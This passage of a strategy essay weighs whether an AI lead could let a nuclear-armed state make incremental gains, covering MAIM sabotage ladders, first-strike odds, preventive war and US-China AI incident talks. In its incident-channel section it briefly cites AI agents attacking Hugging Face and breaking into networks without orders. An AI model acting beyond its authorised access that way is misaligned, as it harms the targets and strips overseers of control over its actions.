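*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that advanced AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with next-generation drones or cyberweapons. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove their nuclear deterrent. AI might do this by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by making missile defenses good enough to stop retaliation.

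Only subnuclear dominance fits the pattern of small gains. An attacker keeps its steps small because the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a state with a strategic monopoly wouldn't need to worry about that. A rival is also unlikely to treat an approaching monopoly as minor. If it learned that someone could soon track all its submarines, it would have a reason to act while they were still safe.

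But a weapon that leaves the rival's arsenal intact can still cross a nuclear threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues' examples of subnuclear weapons include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Using it would be a large step, and under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review it could have drawn a nuclear response. The four-premise argument therefore depends on slower methods, such as theft, economic pressure and crowding at sea.

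### Does a technical lead become power?

The case for the first premise is mainly economic. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so that a country's power would increasingly depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips the country has to run it. Each year's extra output could fund a few more ships or loans to other countries.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that a lead in AI would turn into military dominance so easily. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on global risks, Winter-Levy points out that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, but lost both wars. He also expects armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a new system than researchers take to invent it.

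Those wars show how hard it is to control people who are determined to resist, but they are weaker evidence about gaining markets or influence in other countries. The first premise is therefore most plausible for gains that the rival cares about only moderately. Some of these gains, such as winning customers from the rival's companies with better products, are not incursions and take nothing that nuclear weapons were supposed to protect.

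### Which steps are small?

Most steps in the example are too minor for nuclear retaliation, but what counts as minor depends on how the victim sees it. Suppose the leading state's hackers plant malware in a power company's network so they can get back in later. If a nuclear command center relies on the same network, the rival might think the hackers are preparing for a first strike. Winter-Levy warns that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could set off a spiral of escalation. A state that takes hundreds of small steps has to judge correctly how its rival will interpret each one.

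The rival may also respond to the combined effect of the steps, as Schelling's defender of California does. It can do this without nuclear weapons, by imposing tariffs, building its own drones or looking for allies. The second premise is probably true of nearly every step, but it rules out only a nuclear response.

### Hidden steps and visible power

Some improvements would be very hard to see. Winter-Levy gives the example of a state that uses AI to analyze intelligence it already collects. Its satellites and radio receivers would look the same, but its ability to find mobile launchers might improve greatly. AI could also make individual cyberattacks harder to attribute.

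A broad lead is much harder to hide, because it requires data centers, power stations and factories. Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI companies are easy to spy on, and say an unpatched flaw in Slack or iPhone software would be enough at most of them. The leading state also can't use hidden power to extract a concession, because the rival has to know about a threat before it can give in to it. Although a government may want proof before it punishes a particular attack, it can start rearming on suspicion alone.

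The third premise is therefore weak unless the rival sees the danger but responds too slowly. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress produces a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a "window of vulnerability" opens. This could happen because AI improves within weeks or because a ministry takes years to approve new equipment.

### What a surviving arsenal protects

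Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who have the most to say about the fourth premise, argue that a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack limits what anyone can impose on it. By Winter-Levy's figures, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the issues it cares about most. If pressure threatens its territory or regime, a nuclear-armed state can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

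But Winter-Levy concedes that nuclear deterrence doesn't end coercion, intense competition or even the possibility of outright war, and that AI may produce new kinds of power that nuclear weapons do little to counter. So an AI leader might take over a rival's export markets, win over its partners and dominate disputed waters, but still be unable to choose the rival's government or occupy its cities. Whether that makes the rival "subordinate" depends partly on how the word is defined. The fourth premise is plausible if "subordinate" means losing influence abroad, but doubtful if it means losing independence.

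### A first strike that is 95 percent effective

An AI leader could remove this limit by acquiring a strategic monopoly. Lalwani lists three ways to get one: destroy the rival's entire arsenal at once, disable the networks that would carry an order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. She and Winter-Levy expect AI to help with each but think the defender has good countermeasures, many of them cheap. The defender can hide mobile launchers under netting or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground and could survive a direct hit even if the attacker knew their exact location.

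Suppose an adviser tells a president that AI has made a first strike 95 percent effective. The claim could mean two things:

- **The strike would destroy 95 percent of the rival's missiles.** If the rival has 300, then 15 survive, which is enough to devastate a dozen cities.
- **The strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying every missile.** The president then faces a 1-in-20 chance of nuclear retaliation. If each missile's survival were independent of the others', the strike would need about a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each one (0.95 to the power of 1/300).

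Either way, the strike would be risky, and the estimate could be wrong. Nobody could rehearse the attack on the real targets, and a single error, such as failing to recognize a new type of decoy, could leave many missiles intact. Winter-Levy adds that one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept even a claim of 100 percent certainty without question.

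Strategists disagree about the value of a partly successful strike. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But US policy has long aimed to limit damage from a nuclear war, and on that view losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

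This disagreement matters even if nobody launches a first strike. Suppose both governments believe that a nuclear war would destroy two of one side's cities and all of the other's. The better-protected government could then take risks over a disputed reef that the other would not dare to match. AI might therefore help a state make small gains long before it could disarm its rival, which is a serious problem for Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also doubts that mutual assured destruction would remain a restraint if one side had a large AI lead.

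### Deterring dominance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect rivals to wait and see whether their arsenals still protect them. They propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spy on the developers.
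2. Covertly damage the project, for example by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply through its computers.
4. Bomb the data center or its power plant.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centers are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and would raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

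MAIM would deter mainly by denial, unlike a nuclear threat. A government has less reason to spend heavily on an AI project if it expects someone to sabotage the project.

Covertly sabotaging a nuclear power's AI project would itself be a limited, deniable attack. Spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model) sets the victim back by months but doesn't threaten its survival, so a threat to respond with nuclear weapons would not be credible. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the sabotage would also be hard to attribute, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage.

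The same cover weakens the deterrent, because the developers may not realize that anyone wants them to stop. Suppose 20 of every 100 training runs disappoint for ordinary reasons and a rival secretly spoils 5 others. When a run disappoints, the chance that sabotage was responsible is 5 in 25, or 20 percent. In the earlier example of choosing a response, even sanctions required 50 percent confidence, so the saboteur would probably escape punishment. But the developers might also blame a software fault and try again.

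Thresholds are as hard to draw for AI projects as for bridges. If each training run is slightly larger than the one before, no particular run clearly justifies bombing a data center. The leading state can therefore approach dominance through salami tactics despite MAIM's threat of sabotage. The saboteur can also proceed in small steps, from copying files to damaging chips to shutting off the cooling, but the next step would be bombing a nuclear power's territory. Neither government would know exactly what the other would tolerate.

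### Can a secret weapon deter?

The cyber-conflict scholars Erica Borghard (now Erica Lonergan) and Shawn Lonergan described a related problem in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), eight years before *Superintelligence Strategy*. To make a cyber threat believable, a government has to show that it can carry out the attack, but revealing how it would get into a network lets the target close the gap. They concluded that cyber operations used alone have limited value for coercion.

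Their criticism applies to covert sabotage under MAIM, but Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals partly answer it. One is to describe the escalation ladder in public, to make each side's readiness to sabotage common knowledge without revealing any particular method. Another is to develop many kinds of cyberattack, so that fixing one weakness doesn't end the threat. States can also fall back on missiles, because software updates don't protect data centers against them.

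Having many methods is a good but incomplete answer, because the target still has to take the saboteur's word that they work. Relying on missiles solves the problem of proving capability but brings back the problem of credibility, because the leading state has nuclear weapons too, and its rival would have to be willing to bomb its territory over a computer project whose results nobody can predict.

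### Attacking before it is too late

A rival would be more willing to take that risk if it thought it was about to lose its independence. The leading state could promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger. James Fearon identified this commitment problem in 1995 as a reason for preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

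Some invented numbers show how the rival's expectations matter. Suppose that losing influence abroad would cost it 30, losing its independence 1,000, and a nuclear war 10,000. Assume for simplicity that either of these actions would stop the leading state for good:

| Action | Direct cost | Risk of nuclear war | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Missile strike on data centers | 20 | 2 in 100 | 20 + 200 = 220 |

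If the rival expects to lose only influence, sabotage is worth the risk but a missile strike isn't. If sabotage is no longer possible, a strike becomes worthwhile once the rival sees about a 20 percent chance of losing its independence. The rival doesn't have to be sure that the leading state wants to dominate it or would be able to.

Subnuclear dominance should be less likely than a strategic monopoly to provoke a preventive war, because a rival with a surviving arsenal has less reason to fear for its independence. But the rival may not know which of the two it faces, since software that tracks cargo ships might also help track submarines.

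History gives some reason to doubt that fear of a rising rival is enough to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Winter-Levy attributes its restraint toward the Soviet Union partly to leaders' belief that the public would not accept such a strike and partly to their wish not to start another war. Attacking a country that led in AI and already had a full nuclear arsenal would be far more dangerous. But neither the Soviet Union nor China seemed likely to gain the complete control that some people expect from superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at almost every mental task).

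A rival that fears for its arsenal is more likely to protect it than to attack. It might move its launchers faster, cut back on communications or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Winter-Levy warns that all these measures make accidents more likely. In Schram's model, this added risk makes a defender less willing to fight for minor assets. An AI race could therefore leave more small places open to seizure even if nobody achieved dominance.

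### Showing restraint

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They also want governments to let rivals inspect AI projects, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. In time, AI systems might inspect projects and report whether they obey agreed limits, without disclosing their code. Building data centers far from cities would reduce deaths if an attack came.

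Leaving a data center unfortified is a lot to ask, because it also exposes the center to terrorists and to rivals with worse motives. Inspections seem more promising, but they would work better for some dangers than for others. Rivals could see a network of ocean sensors or a large missile-defense system under construction, so a promise not to build one would be fairly easy to check. They would find it much harder to check a promise not to search old satellite images for mobile launchers.

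Lalwani's suggestions require less trust. She wants governments to look for weaknesses in their nuclear systems that advanced AI could exploit, and to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon they must build first. In the numerical example, a leader who boasts about coming dominance could push the rival's estimate above 20 percent, even if the boast was false.

### The US-China channel

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 25, after a Trump-Xi summit, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

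The channel could help most with accidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, Washington could explain this before Beijing concluded that it was under attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

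A threshold that high would exclude most small steps toward dominance. A channel would also make it easier for an attacker to claim that a deliberate intrusion was an accident, although the attacker would then have to answer questions about the claim. Both problems depend on details that the governments had not settled by mid-November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the agreement would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the channel.

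Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He had also described the agreement much more broadly, as covering "any military decisions." If it covers only major operations, it may not apply to a few drones crossing a border. By November 28, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

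The two governments had scheduled another AI dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), but it isn't clear whether the meeting took place or whether the incident channel is working yet. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*).
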